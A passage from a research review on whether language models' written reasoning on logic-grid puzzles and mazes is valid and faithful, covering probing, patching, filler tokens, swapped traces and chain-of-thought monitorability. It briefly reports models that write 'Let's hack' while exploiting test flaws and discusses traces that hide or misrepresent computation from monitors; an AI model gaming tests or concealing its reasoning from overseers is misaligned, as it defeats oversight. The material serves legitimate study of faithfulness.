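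Scratchpads may help a model by giving it storage or additional passes through its layers, and recursive models also offer a way to compare these explanations. Sapunov (2026), in *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, trained a model that applies a single block of layers up to 18 times. He gave it memory tokens, which are extra positions that hold internal vectors and correspond to no text. The model solved about 2.5% of hard Sudokus without memory tokens and 57.4% with eight.

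More memory tokens could partly replace passes. When training penalised extra steps, a model with eight memory tokens used an average of 11.6 passes, while one with 32 used 10.3 and was about as accurate. With 64, the average fell to 8.3, but accuracy was two percentage points lower. Each result comes from a single training run. Sapunov points out that other recursive designs solve Sudoku without memory tokens, so the need for separate storage is specific to this architecture.

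Attention patterns in Sapunov's model also came to follow rows, columns and boxes over successive passes. He identifies heads that mainly read from the memory and others that seem to apply Sudoku's constraints. This fits what Kniazev and Fijalkow found in a different kind of network, but Sapunov relied on how the attention patterns looked and did not ablate the heads to test what they do.

These models show that a long search through constraints doesn't need words, although ordinary language models have no such internal loop.

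### General language models and clue-based puzzles

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, probed general language models on zebra puzzles. They turned the puzzles into true-or-false and multiple-choice questions and asked whether a probe could find the correct answer in the last layer before the model had written anything. These are the results for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters:

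| Puzzle difficulty | True or false | Always guessing the commonest answer | Multiple choice | Always guessing the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80.65% | 50% | 78.90% | 40.00% |
| Medium | 63.65% | 50% | 49.55% | 28.57% |
| High | 60.25% | 50% | 37.00% | 22.22% |

The same procedure scored close to chance on a network with random weights. The probe therefore finds a good deal of information about the answer after the model reads an easy puzzle, but only a little after it reads a hard one. Each question also covers much less than a whole grid, so even 80% accuracy is far from solving the puzzle.

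Further training hardly changed this. Zhang and colleagues compared the base model with six related ones, including reasoning models. Across the versions of the zebra questions, the best of them scored at most 5.3 percentage points higher than the base model on the probes, but 13 to 33 points higher on written answers. The correct answer became easier to read from the activations during the written reasoning. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to the content of the text rather than to the extra computation that writing allows.

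These results make it less likely that reasoning models usually solve hard puzzles while reading them and then write a trace that plays no part in finding the answer. They leave that possibility open for easy puzzles and can't rule it out completely for hard ones, because the answer might be present in a form the probe couldn't read. Besides the classifier, Zhang and colleagues trained a small adjustment to the model's input vectors, which might help the network compute an answer it would not otherwise have reached. The results also don't show which deductions led to the answer, only that it becomes readable during the trace.

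Other work uses knights and knaves, puzzles about people who either always tell the truth or always lie. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama3-8B and GPT-4o mini on such puzzles using only the final answers. Training on puzzles with one number of people generally improved accuracy on puzzles with other numbers. From this and other tests, including probes of Llama's layers, they conclude that the models learn to reason as well as memorise. This is further evidence that models can do some deduction without written steps. But eight people allow only 2⁸ = 256 combinations of knights and knaves, about as many as the 216 grids of the three-house puzzle.

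Patching results can differ sharply between general models. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) tests everyday practical constraints instead of puzzles. Copying activations encoding a constraint from one prompt into another strongly shifted Qwen3-14B's decision, but had no measurable effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, although a probe could read the constraint from gpt-oss-20b's activations with 88% accuracy. A mechanism found in one language model may therefore be missing from another or work differently.

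The Sudoku findings apply only partly to logic-grid puzzles. Every Sudoku has the same 27 rows, columns and boxes, so a network can reserve attention heads for particular regions and neurons for particular cells. The all-different condition in logic-grid puzzles is just as regular, and a model trained only on zebra puzzles could plausibly develop heads that suppress a drink already placed in another house. But the clues change with every puzzle, so a network can't reserve a head for "the cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker". Unlike the Sudoku network, it has to read each clue, find the values in it, and apply the relation to them.

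General language models are even further removed, because they also have to interpret English and weren't built around one puzzle. None of these experiments patches such a model's activations while it solves a logic-grid puzzle. To test the sentence about milk, a researcher could train a probe to detect which house the model has assigned to milk, and apply it just before the model writes the "3". Patching that signal to indicate house 2 would show whether the written number depends on it. To check the cited reason, the researcher would also have to find where the network represents clues 4 and 6, and disable each representation in turn.

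## What it means for a deduction step to be valid and to be faithful

The step "milk is in house 3" is valid if it follows from the clues, regardless of how the model reached it. If the model writes that it combined clues 4 and 6, the step is faithful only if the model actually reached the conclusion that way. Researchers sometimes use the same words for both properties.

### Labels that a solver can assign

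Ali and colleagues raised accuracy on ZebraLogic with SPRING, a method that rewards good deductions during training. They define several kinds of step for it. Each step has an explanation in English and a formal statement *z*, and the solver reads only the formal statement.

Let *D* be the rules that hold in any puzzle of the same size, such as the all-different condition. Let *C* be the clues, and *P* the formal steps the model has already written, leaving out contradictory ones. A set of statements is satisfiable if at least one grid makes them all true, and ¬*z* means that *z* is false.

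| Label | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | *D* ∪ *C* ∪ {*z*} is satisfiable, but *D* ∪ *C* ∪ {¬*z*} is not | Milk is not in house 2 |
| Tautological | *D* ∪ {¬*z*} is not satisfiable | Milk is not in both house 1 and house 2 |
| Novel | *z* is valid, not tautological and not equivalent to a clue, and *D* ∪ *P* ∪ {¬*z*} is satisfiable | Milk is in house 3 (as the first step) |
| Contradictory | *D* ∪ *C* ∪ *P* ∪ {*z*} is not satisfiable | Arnold is in house 3 |

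The first example is valid but not novel, because it only restates clue 6.

Novelty depends on what the model has already written. Suppose it writes that milk is not in house 1, that milk is not in house 2, and then that milk is in house 3. The last step isn't novel, because it follows from the first two by the all-different condition. The same statement would be novel if the model started with it and gave no grounds.

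The definitions have no label for a supposition, so if a model began a proof by contradiction with "cooking is in house 1", that step would count as contradictory. The model could avoid this by writing "if cooking is in house 1, then milk is in house 2", which is valid.

The solver also takes its clues from the model, which has to translate them into formulas before it starts reasoning. If the model mistranslates a clue but the formulas still have exactly one solution, as when it drops the "not" from clue 1, a false statement such as "Peter is in house 2" counts as valid. A separate reward for the correct grid should still penalise the mistake.

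### Why a lucky guess counts as valid

A statement about the grid is valid if it holds in every grid that satisfies the clues, and contradictory if it holds in none. When a puzzle has only one solution, statements that are true of that solution are valid and all others are contradictory. Checking a statement against the answer key therefore gives the same label as running a solver.

A model that guesses the drink in house 3 has a one-in-three chance of writing "milk", and a correct guess is both valid and novel. If a model recalled the whole grid and listed its nine cells, six would count as novel, two for each attribute, because the third cell always follows from the other two.

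Blind guessing is still a poor strategy under these rewards, because wrong guesses are contradictory. But a model that deduces the answer in writing receives the same labels as one that reliably reaches it some other way.

This problem affects puzzles with several solutions less. Without clue 3, for example, "gardening is in house 1" would be neither valid nor contradictory, so a guess would not count as a valid step. Ali and colleagues also use puzzles from a law school admission test, whose conditions may allow several arrangements as long as only one answer option is correct.

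### Checking a step against its reasons

A stricter test uses only the premises that the step cites. If *E* is the set of cited clues and earlier steps, then *D* ∪ *E* must be satisfiable and *D* ∪ *E* ∪ {¬*z*} must be unsatisfiable. The step "Milk is in house 3, by clues 4 and 6" passes, but it would fail if it cited clues 1 and 3 instead, even though the conclusion is true.

A model could pass this test every time by citing all six clues. To prevent that, the checker can also require that the conclusion no longer follows if any cited premise is removed, as ZebraTutor does when it looks for explanations.

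The stricter test also separates new mistakes from inherited ones. Suppose a model wrongly writes that milk is in house 2 and then writes "Eric is in house 2, by clue 2 and the previous step". The second statement is false, but it follows from the premises it cites, so the mistake is in the first step.

Passing the stricter test shows that a step is a sound argument, but not that the model used that argument. The model could have already computed the milk's position and added a citation afterwards.

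Terms used in other research can obscure this difference. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026), a benchmark built from written solutions to mathematics problems, divides faithfulness into "causality" and "coverage". Causality here means that each step follows logically from the preceding ones, which is validity relative to the earlier text. It does not concern what caused the model's answer.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

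Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it represents the process behind a model's answer, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. They advise against testing faithfulness with human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also advise against using correct answers as a standard, since a faithful explanation of a wrong answer should describe the mistake.

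An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that is supposed to highlight the words a model relied on. Instead, it highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn which answers to trust, although the highlighting never shows what the model relied on.

In *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked two experts to label more than 1,000 traces as faithful or unfaithful. The traces came from questions about logic, mathematics, biology and general facts, not grid puzzles. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the model's internal reasoning, so the experts looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, most often a skipped step. The experts' final labels agreed closely, but only after they had discussed their disagreements and discarded the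 cases they couldn't resolve. Their agreement is evidence that the flaws are really in the text, but not that a trace without such flaws describes what the network did.

Readers can also miss flaws in the text. Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps from the middle of correct mathematical solutions and asked three language models to rate how complete the reasoning was. The ratings still averaged around 3 on a scale from 0 to 4.

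It helps to divide faithfulness into two properties that researchers can test separately:

- **Causal dependence:** changing a written step would change what the model concludes.
- **Completeness:** the trace mentions everything that made a substantial difference to the answer.

Causal dependence supports faithfulness only if the conclusion changes in the way the step's meaning implies. If an experimenter changes "milk is in house 3" to "milk is in house 2", a model that uses the step should move Eric to house 2. If the model instead produces a jumbled grid, it may only be reacting to unfamiliar text.

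An explanation can only be more or less complete, because no readable text could list every operation in a network. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any explanation is an approximation and loses information. They call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and ask researchers to measure whether explanations are faithful enough for a particular use.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) uses a test that is relevant to both validity and faithfulness. The test counts a trace as faithful if the trace helps a second model predict the first model's answer to a changed question. In the three-house puzzle, an experimenter could change clue 6 to "The milk drinker is not in house 3." A reader who believed the model's stated justification, "by clues 4 and 6", would predict that the model now puts milk in house 2.

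However, anyone who can solve the changed puzzle would make the same prediction without reading the trace, so Hase and Potts compare predictions made with and without it. They also keep only the generated related questions on which the two models disagree about the correct answer. On logic-grid puzzles, this test would therefore be most informative where the solving model makes mistakes.

### Four traces of the same puzzle

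Each of the following traces comes from an imaginary model that gives the correct grid for the three-house puzzle:

- **A:** The model writes "Eric is not in house 1, by clues 2 and 4". It then places milk by clues 4 and 6, and Eric by clue 2, without using the first line.
- **B:** It writes "Clue 4 puts the cook to the left of the milk, so the milk is in the last house", and this really is the rule it follows.
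- **C:** It writes "Milk is in house 3, by clues 4 and 6" and uses that step, but a user's remark that Eric probably lives at the far end also influenced it.
- **D:** It settles on the whole grid while reading the puzzle and then writes a perfect derivation.

| Trace | Follows from all the clues | Follows from the reasons given | The answer depends on it | Mentions every influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
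| A (first line) | yes | yes | no | no |
| B | yes | no | yes | yes |
| C | yes | yes | yes | no |
| D | yes | yes | no | possibly |

Trace B is the most faithful of the four traces and the only one with faulty reasoning. Clue 4 allows milk in house 2 as well as house 3. In another puzzle, the same rule would give a wrong answer, and the trace would help a reader find out why.

In trace C, the clues and the remark might each have been enough to put milk in house 3. If so, removing only the remark or only clue 6 would leave the answer unchanged, and an experimenter who removed one at a time could wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

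Shen and colleagues call cases like trace D post-hoc reasoning, meaning that the steps justify an answer the model had already reached. Such a trace could still be accurate even though the answer didn't depend on the text, because the network might have combined clues 4 and 6 internally and then described doing so. A researcher has to look inside the network to find out whether the written steps describe how it reached the answer.

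### The argument from serial computation

On hard puzzles, a model may be unable to work as in trace D. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that models have to do part of their reasoning in writing when a task is difficult enough. Applied to logic-grid puzzles, the argument goes like this:

1. Some puzzles take a long chain of steps, each of which needs the result of the one before.
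2. A transformer can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps in one pass through its layers.
3. Information can return from a later layer to an earlier one only through a written token.
4. On those puzzles, some intermediate results must therefore pass through the text.
5. Models learn from human writing to use words roughly as people do.
6. A person who reads the text can therefore follow at least part of the reasoning.

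Whether the first premise holds for a given puzzle depends on how much a network can do in parallel. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have to limit the width of the computations they consider, because a large enough lookup table could replace any long chain. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit at 10²⁶ elementary operations. A program that used a few thousand operations per grid could check all 1.4 × 10¹⁷ grids of a six-by-six puzzle in parallel and stay well below that limit. Language models do far less work than this while reading a puzzle, so they would need a method that takes fewer operations, which may require a longer chain.

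The second and third premises have better support. Without written steps, a transformer can solve only highly parallel problems, in a class called TC⁰. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), allowing a number of written steps logarithmic in the input's length extends this only slightly, and allowing a linear number extends it further. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are the ones a conventional computer can solve in polynomial time. Because logic-grid puzzles are NP-complete, even a polynomial number of steps can't be enough to solve all of them unless P = NP.

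The depth of a single pass also seems to have grown slowly. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's current frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. The statement comes from the developer and includes no figures for the depth itself.

The fifth premise is the weakest, because none of these theorems requires the tokens to be readable.

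#### Computing over dots

Experiments with filler tokens test how much a model can gain from text without content. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a small transformer to decide whether any three items in a list of digit strings add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. It couldn't solve the longer lists when it had to answer immediately, but it solved them all when it first produced a row of dots. The network can add a different pair of items at each dot's position, then compare every result with the rest of the list.

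The model learned to use the dots only from training examples with the same parallel structure, not from examples in which later steps depended on earlier results. Pfau and colleagues explain that filler can't support these sequential computations, and that even a polynomial number of dots leaves a transformer within TC⁰.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that some large models benefit from filler without special training. One task is a short chain of equations, such as "ab = 51; da = 2ab − 21; what is 3da − 79?" DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of these problems when it had to answer immediately, and up to 61% when the prompt contained filler between the question and the answer.

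Brauer and colleagues could read the intermediate values from the activations at the dots. They also copied the internal states at those positions from one problem into another. This changed the answer in about 35% of cases, and in 6% the model gave the answer to the problem the states came from. The model had therefore used what it computed at the dots, although a reader could learn nothing from them.

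These results don't refute the fourth step of the argument. The dots gave the model more room for parallel work, but the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as in a single pass without filler. On a logic-grid puzzle, filler might help a network test many values against the clues at once, but it couldn't support an indefinitely long chain in which milk determines Eric's house, Eric's house determines Arnold's, and so on.

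But the results make a trace's length weaker evidence that its content is useful, because a thousand words about milk and Eric also give the network a thousand positions in which to compute something else.

Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could use tokens with meanings that people can't decode, but argue that training on human text gives models a strong tendency to use written reasoning much as people do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues agree, but add that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write whatever helps solve the problem, and that more of it could weaken this tendency. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately ignore this effect in their measure of depth. They count ordinary tokens as readable if the model first learned them from human text, even if later training has made its traces illegible. Their measure therefore bounds how much serial computation can happen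 between tokens, but doesn't show whether the tokens mean what they appear to mean.

### The argument from imitation

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people should stop treating traces as records of thought. They are concerned with the raw text a model writes before its answer, not the summaries that companies show to users. Their argument has roughly this form:

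1. Models learn from text in which people reason, so they can reproduce the style of reasoning whatever process produces their answers.
2. Reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer, so it doesn't directly favour steps that are valid or that describe the computation.
3. When researchers use traces that a program can check, they find correct answers after invalid traces, and models trained on traces swapped between different mazes can still do well.
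4. A sensible-looking trace is therefore no proof that the steps led logically to the answer, and users shouldn't trust the answer because of it.

The conclusion matters because traces are persuasive. Kambhampati and colleagues cite their own experiment, in which people who couldn't check a model's answers independently were more likely to accept wrong answers if they saw a trace or its summary than if they saw only the answer.

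The third premise supports this conclusion better than it supports the broader claim that traces reveal nothing about how a model works. An invalid trace may still describe the process, as in trace B. Kambhampati and colleagues' main question, as they define it, is whether the prompt and the trace lead to the solution in a logically interpretable way, which is a question about validity. The swapped traces are stronger evidence against faithfulness, since a trace about a different maze can't describe how the model solved this one.

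DeepSeek-R1 sometimes writes "aha", which its developers took as a sign of sudden insight. Kambhampati and colleagues object that the model has no internal state that could change in this way, and that its next pass differs only in having one more token as input. But the model may have detected an error in the earlier text during the pass that produced the "aha". Researchers could look for evidence of this in the activations, so we can't determine from the architecture alone whether the word means anything.

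As an alternative, Kambhampati and colleagues suggest treating a trace as an addition to the prompt. For a task *T*, some extra text *A* makes a correct answer more likely:

P(correct answer given *T* + *A*) > P(correct answer given *T*).

Training teaches the model to produce such text, and the formula doesn't require *A* to make sense to a person. This is presented as a speculative direction for research. It is also compatible with readable traces, since "milk is in house 3" may make the correct grid more likely because the model uses the sentence's meaning.

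Korbak and colleagues agree that traces are incomplete, but argue that they can still be informative. Models that exploit flaws in a test often write that they are doing so, sometimes as plainly as "Let's hack", so a monitor that reads the traces can catch some of these cases. Similarly, if a model solving the three-house puzzle writes "I'll just guess house 3", that is useful evidence that it guessed, though a model may also guess without writing so.

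The two groups draw opposite conclusions about training. Kambhampati and colleagues would let developers optimise the trace only for correct answers, even if it stopped resembling language, and have a separate program check the solutions. This would work well for logic-grid puzzles, because a solver can check the grid. Korbak and colleagues want developers to keep traces readable because they may show signs of bad intentions that a check of the final answer could miss.

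*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes tracking legibility, which is whether a reader can follow a trace, and coverage, which is whether the trace contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Both are easier to measure than faithfulness, and a language model does the rating. Trace D would score well on both, even though the model had chosen its solution to the grid before it started writing.

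## Whether correct steps and correct answers go together

A program can check a model's written steps as well as its final grid, so every attempt at a puzzle falls into one of four groups. For the three-house puzzle, they might look like this:

| Trace | Grid | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Right | The model places milk by clues 4 and 6 and Eric by clue 2, then completes the grid. |
| Sound | Wrong | Every deduction is valid, but the model swaps Arnold and Peter when it writes the grid. |
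| Unsound | Right | The model writes "Clue 4 puts the milk in the last house" and then the correct grid. |
| Unsound | Wrong | The model overlooks clue 6, puts milk in house 2 and puts Eric there too. |

If sound traces nearly always came with right grids, and unsound ones with wrong grids, a reader could use the steps to judge the answer. The steps might still not reflect how the model reached its answer, because a network that solved the puzzle internally could write a good derivation when it succeeded and a bad one when it failed. Many sound traces with wrong grids would mean that models often depart from their own deductions. If many right grids came with unsound traces, then the steps models write would often be insufficient to derive their answers.

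### Mostly true steps, mostly wrong grids

In *Step-by-Step Reasoning to Solve Grid Puzzles*, Tyagi, Parmar and colleagues (2024) examined each sentence in the reasoning traces of five models from 2023 and 2024. Their GridPuzzle dataset has 274 logic-grid puzzles from a puzzle website. GPT-4 did best but solved only 14 of them (5.11%).

Tyagi and colleagues split each sentence of a trace into a premise and a conclusion and gave it one of five labels: both right, both wrong, only the premise right, only the conclusion right, or no conclusion. Nine sub-categories describe what went wrong. For example, a premise can be invented, incomplete, wrongly assumed or inherited from an earlier mistake, and a conclusion can be wrong because the model failed to eliminate every option it should have. They developed this list by reading 150 traces, and GPT-4o then labelled all 1,370.

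In more than 46% of GPT-4's sentences, both the premise and the conclusion were correct. More than 55% of Gemini Pro's sentences drew no conclusion and mostly repeated clues or earlier results. The most common mistakes were wrong conclusions drawn from correct premises. Correct deductions came mainly in the first half of a trace and mistakes mainly in the second, so a trace can be mostly correct and still end in a wrong grid.

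A simple calculation gives a similar result. GPT-4 wrote about 21 steps per puzzle. At 87% accuracy per step, only about 5% of traces would contain no mistakes if mistakes were independent.

Tyagi and colleagues also used the solution to check every pairing that a model accepted or rejected. GPT-4 scored 0.59 out of 1 on average. Chance accounts for part of this score, because when a category has four values, a random exclusion such as "Sam is not 2014" is right three times out of four.

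The error labels are also rough. GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' on about 86% of steps in a sample of 20 traces. In one printed example, GPT-4o marks a conclusion containing "UCLA must be 62%" as wrong on the grounds that UCLA is already known to be 62%. Because the models solved so few puzzles, GridPuzzle provides little evidence of how often a correct grid follows an unsound trace.

### How a mistake spreads

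An earlier study followed mistakes from one step to the next. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, compared models' written solutions with those of a program that always fills the cell needing the fewest clues. They treated each solution as a graph in which every partly filled grid depends on earlier ones, and sorted the steps into four types. Suppose a model has wrongly put milk in house 2:

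| Type | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | The step and everything it depends on are right | Gardening is in house 1 |
| Local error | The earlier steps are right, but this one is wrong | Milk is in house 2 |
| Propagation error | The step follows correctly from a wrong earlier step | Eric is in house 2 |
| Restoration error | The result is right, but it doesn't follow from the steps before it | Eric is in house 3 |

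Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-4 with worked examples in its prompt, and a version of GPT-3 that they trained on written solutions. Almost all the earliest steps were fully correct, but the share of fully correct steps fell towards zero deeper in the graph. Propagation errors were usually more common than local ones. The logic-grid puzzles also produced many restoration errors, which the researchers take as a sign of memorisation.

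A restoration error on these puzzles could also come from a blind guess, which would be right about Eric's house one time in three, or from a model that misplaced the milk but still worked out Eric's position from the clues. Whatever the explanation, a model that writes "Eric is in house 3" after "milk is in house 2" hasn't followed its own text. We would expect a propagation error from a model that does follow its text, but a single misreading of clue 6 inside the network could also produce both wrong placements. Dziri and colleagues had no access to the models' activations and acknowledge that they could establish only a correlation between the output and the text before it.

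*Faith and Fate* reports that 82.3% of the trained GPT-3's correct answers to four-digit by two-digit multiplication problems came with at least one mistake in the working.

Dziri and colleagues also argue mathematically that mistakes must accumulate. Let ε be the chance of a mistake at each step and *c* the highest possible chance of getting back on track after one. The chance *s*ₙ of being right after *n* steps then satisfies

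*s*ₙ ≤ (1 − ε − *c*) *s*ₙ₋₁ + *c*,

and in the long run it can't stay above *c*/(*c* + ε). With a 2% error rate and no recovery, a model would still be right after 100 steps only about 13% of the time. If it could recover from a mistake with a chance of 18% at each step, the long-run limit would be 90%.

The conclusion that transformers fail rapidly on larger problems therefore depends on the assumption that they rarely recover from mistakes. Reasoning models recheck and withdraw earlier steps, and several now solve more than 90% of ZebraLogic puzzles. The assumption looks wrong for these models, unless they make hardly any mistakes.

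### Finding the bad step in a long trace

The traces of reasoning models contain many mistakes. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B three attempts at each ZebraLogic puzzle, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. It solved the puzzle in 70.2% of attempts and ran out of tokens in 27.0%, so it rarely gave a wrong grid.

ARBOR is a program that tracks what a trace has established so far. A language model first translates each sentence into one of seven operations, such as deriving a fact, assuming one, checking one or closing a line of reasoning. The program then uses those operations to build a tree in which each result is attached to the result it depends on. It applies fixed rules to compare every new step with the tree and flag eleven kinds of failure, including repeated work and abandoning a case that could still have led to the solution.

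In one ZebraLogic trace, the model splits the problem into two cases at step 66. It contradicts its assumption for the first case at step 90 but doesn't close that case until step 112. A reward model trained to rate individual steps missed the contradiction and flagged the correct retraction at step 112. Human annotators confirmed 78% of the unsupported deductions that ARBOR flagged across three tasks, compared with 9% of the steps flagged by the reward model. The reward model was built for mathematics, so the comparison is not very fair.

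The most relevant failure here is the infeasible derivation, a result that the model's earlier results don't permit. Li and colleagues looked for it in ZebraLogic, the 24 Game (combining four numbers to make 24) and PlanBench (planning problems such as stacking blocks).

| | ZebraLogic | 24 Game | PlanBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with an infeasible derivation | 60% | 56% | 96% |
| Wrong answers that depend on one | 35% | 65% | 79% |
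| Right answers that depend on one | 15% | 1% | 13% |
| Infeasible derivations the model never checked | 59% | 44% | 40% |
| Caught by the model's first later check | 5% | 24% | 31% |

An answer in the 24 Game is a single arithmetic expression, so one wrong calculation usually ruins it. In a logic-grid puzzle like those in ZebraLogic, the clues remain available after a mistake, and other deductions may determine the same cell. Only 6% of the infeasible derivations on ZebraLogic were on the path to the final answer.

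About 2,000 of the ZebraLogic answers in the comparison were right and only 82 were wrong. At the rates in the table, roughly 90% of answers that depended on an infeasible derivation were still right, compared with about 97% of the others, so an unsound step is only weak evidence of a wrong grid on these puzzles. Once Li and colleagues took trace length into account, an infeasible derivation did not significantly predict a wrong answer on ZebraLogic, though it did on the other two tasks. With so few wrong ZebraLogic answers, a modest effect would be hard to detect.

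The language model that translates the sentences also adds uncertainty. It chose an acceptable operation for about 94% of the ZebraLogic steps in a reference set, but it extracted the content exactly right in only 78% of the steps that had any. Infeasible derivations make up about one step in 90, so mistranslations could account for some of them. Other infeasible derivations may be missed, because ARBOR tests a derived fact against the earlier results and the rules of the problem, and a lucky guess would pass if those rules include the clues.

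In 17% of the unsuccessful ZebraLogic attempts, the trace contained a complete and correct solution, but the model kept going. Most of these attempts ended at the token limit.

### Search traces that a program can replay

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) used mazes, partly because English sentences are hard to check exactly. They trained transformers to write out a search by A*, a standard pathfinding algorithm, and then give a path through a 30×30 grid. A* keeps a list of open cells and scores each one by adding the distance travelled to reach it and the estimated distance left to the goal. It repeatedly closes the cell with the lowest total and opens that cell's neighbours, until it closes the goal.

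The training traces record every cell that A* opens or closes, with both distances. A checker replays the model's trace and rejects it at the first illegal operation, such as entering a wall or closing a cell that was never open. It also rejects the trace if the model's final path differs from the one the search found. A single error therefore invalidates a trace of several thousand tokens.

The networks had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens, and were trained from scratch. One learned from 500,000 mazes without loops, and another from 500,000 mazes that could contain loops. On new mazes of the type each had trained on, the first network found a correct path 79.9% of the time and the second 56.2%. The trace was invalid for 2.3% of the first network's correct paths and 18.9% of the second's. Invalid traces were more common on mazes that needed a longer search than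 any in training. For a network trained on 50,000 mazes, nearly half of the correct paths in the hardest group had invalid traces.

Valmeekam and colleagues describe this as a "pronounced lack of correlation" between correct solutions and valid traces. Their own numbers don't support such a strong statement. Combining their figures for accuracy, validity and error types gives the following shares of all 5,000 test mazes, which came from five different maze generators:

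| Network | Valid trace, right path | Valid trace, wrong path | Invalid trace, right path | Invalid trace, wrong path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without loops | 41.7% | 0.9% | 1.7% | 55.7% |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 47.2% | 0.6% | 1.5% | 50.6% |
| Trained with loops | 38.7% | 1.1% | 6.1% | 54.2% |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 32.4% | 0.4% | 35.7% | 31.4% |

Before reinforcement learning, valid traces and right paths nearly always went together. This is partly by definition, because the checker counts a trace as invalid when the path doesn't match it. It also partly reflects general breakdowns in the model's output, since about a third of all traces contained text the checker couldn't parse. Even so, a reader could have used a trace's validity to predict whether the path was right and seldom been wrong.

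A repeat of the experiment with a different random seed is probably consistent with this, with validity between 91% and 98% among correct paths. The reported figures for correct paths go as low as 18.7%, but each is slightly below the network's accuracy on the same mazes, so they are probably shares of all mazes. Converting them to shares of correct paths gives the higher range.

After reinforcement learning, both networks found more correct paths. The network trained without loops kept writing valid traces, but the one trained with loops wrote fewer of them, and more than half of its correct paths now came with an invalid trace. Further training for better answers can therefore break a close connection between valid steps and correct answers, even when the network first learned only from valid steps.

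#### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the training data so that each maze came with its own correct path but the search trace of some other maze. Networks trained this way never wrote a valid trace. They found the path about as often as networks trained on correct traces, and sometimes much more often:

| Traces in training | Mazes without loops | Mazes with loops |
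|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | not reported |
| Correct | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| Swapped | 83.3% | 89.1% |

Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the networks trained on swapped traces to 99.5% and 98.5%, but they still produced no valid traces. Training on a mix of swapped and unswapped traces worked less well than training on only one kind. As the share of swapped traces grew, accuracy first fell and then recovered. Valmeekam and colleagues take this as a sign that it matters more for traces to be consistent than meaningful.

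A swapped trace may help in the same way that rows of dots helped the transformers of Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, by giving the network more positions at which to compute. The experiment doesn't show that the network trained on correct traces ignored them, because two networks can score equally well even if only one uses its trace. Correct traces contain the path, so a network trained on them can learn to read it from there, while training on swapped traces doesn't encourage this.

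### From mazes to logic-grid puzzles

The maze results are relevant to logic-grid puzzles because researchers train models for both in similar ways. A* produces a search trace for a maze much as a solver produces a deduction sequence for a puzzle, and reinforcement learning for reasoning often rewards only the final answer. A puzzle version of the swapping experiment would pair the clues about Eric, Peter and Arnold with a derivation from a different three-house puzzle, followed by the correct grid for the original clues.

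There are good reasons to doubt that the outcome would be the same. The maze networks were small and had not been trained on English, so they could learn how to use "close" and "create" only from the traces. A general language model has already learned to use sentences about houses and drinks before puzzle training. An A* trace also mostly keeps track of distances, while each deduction in a logic-grid puzzle removes possibilities that later steps would otherwise have to consider.

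Valmeekam and colleagues tested a general model too, by training Qwen3-8B on 50,000 loop-free mazes with the search written in English. They regard the preliminary results as consistent with their main findings, but the advantage of swapped traces disappeared:

| Traces in training | Same type of maze | Loop-free mazes with long corridors | Cave-like mazes | Mazes with random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
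| None | 99.7% | 78.2% | 61.5% | 0.2% |
| Correct | 100.0% | 99.3% | 53.4% | 6.0% |
| Swapped | 98.0% | 76.6% | 38.1% | 0.7% |

Correct traces gave better results than swapped ones on every type of maze, including a fifth type with results close to those in the first column. Swapped traces gave worse results than no traces on four of the five types. On loop-free mazes, every correct path from the model trained on correct traces came with a valid trace. The content of the trace therefore seems to matter in a pretrained model, at least on unfamiliar mazes. However, Qwen3-8B's earlier training may have included maze problems, which would explain why it did so well without traces.

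### Right answers after broken arguments

When a correct answer follows an unsound trace, something other than the written argument must have contributed, such as a deduction the model didn't write down, a second look at the clues, or luck. The model may still have used the trace.

In the maze network trained with loops, the share of traces whose first error was closing a cell that was never open rose from 18% to 40% after reinforcement learning. The network may have stopped writing down some of the cells it was considering while using the rest of its search record as before. Or it may have stopped using the record to find its answer. The checker rejects the trace in both cases, as it does a trace copied from another maze, so a rejection doesn't show whether the network used the record.

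"Clue 4 puts the milk in the last house" is ambiguous in the same way. The model might have used clue 6 to rule out house 2 without writing this down, then used the written position of the milk to place Eric. The text would be incomplete, but the answer would still depend on it.

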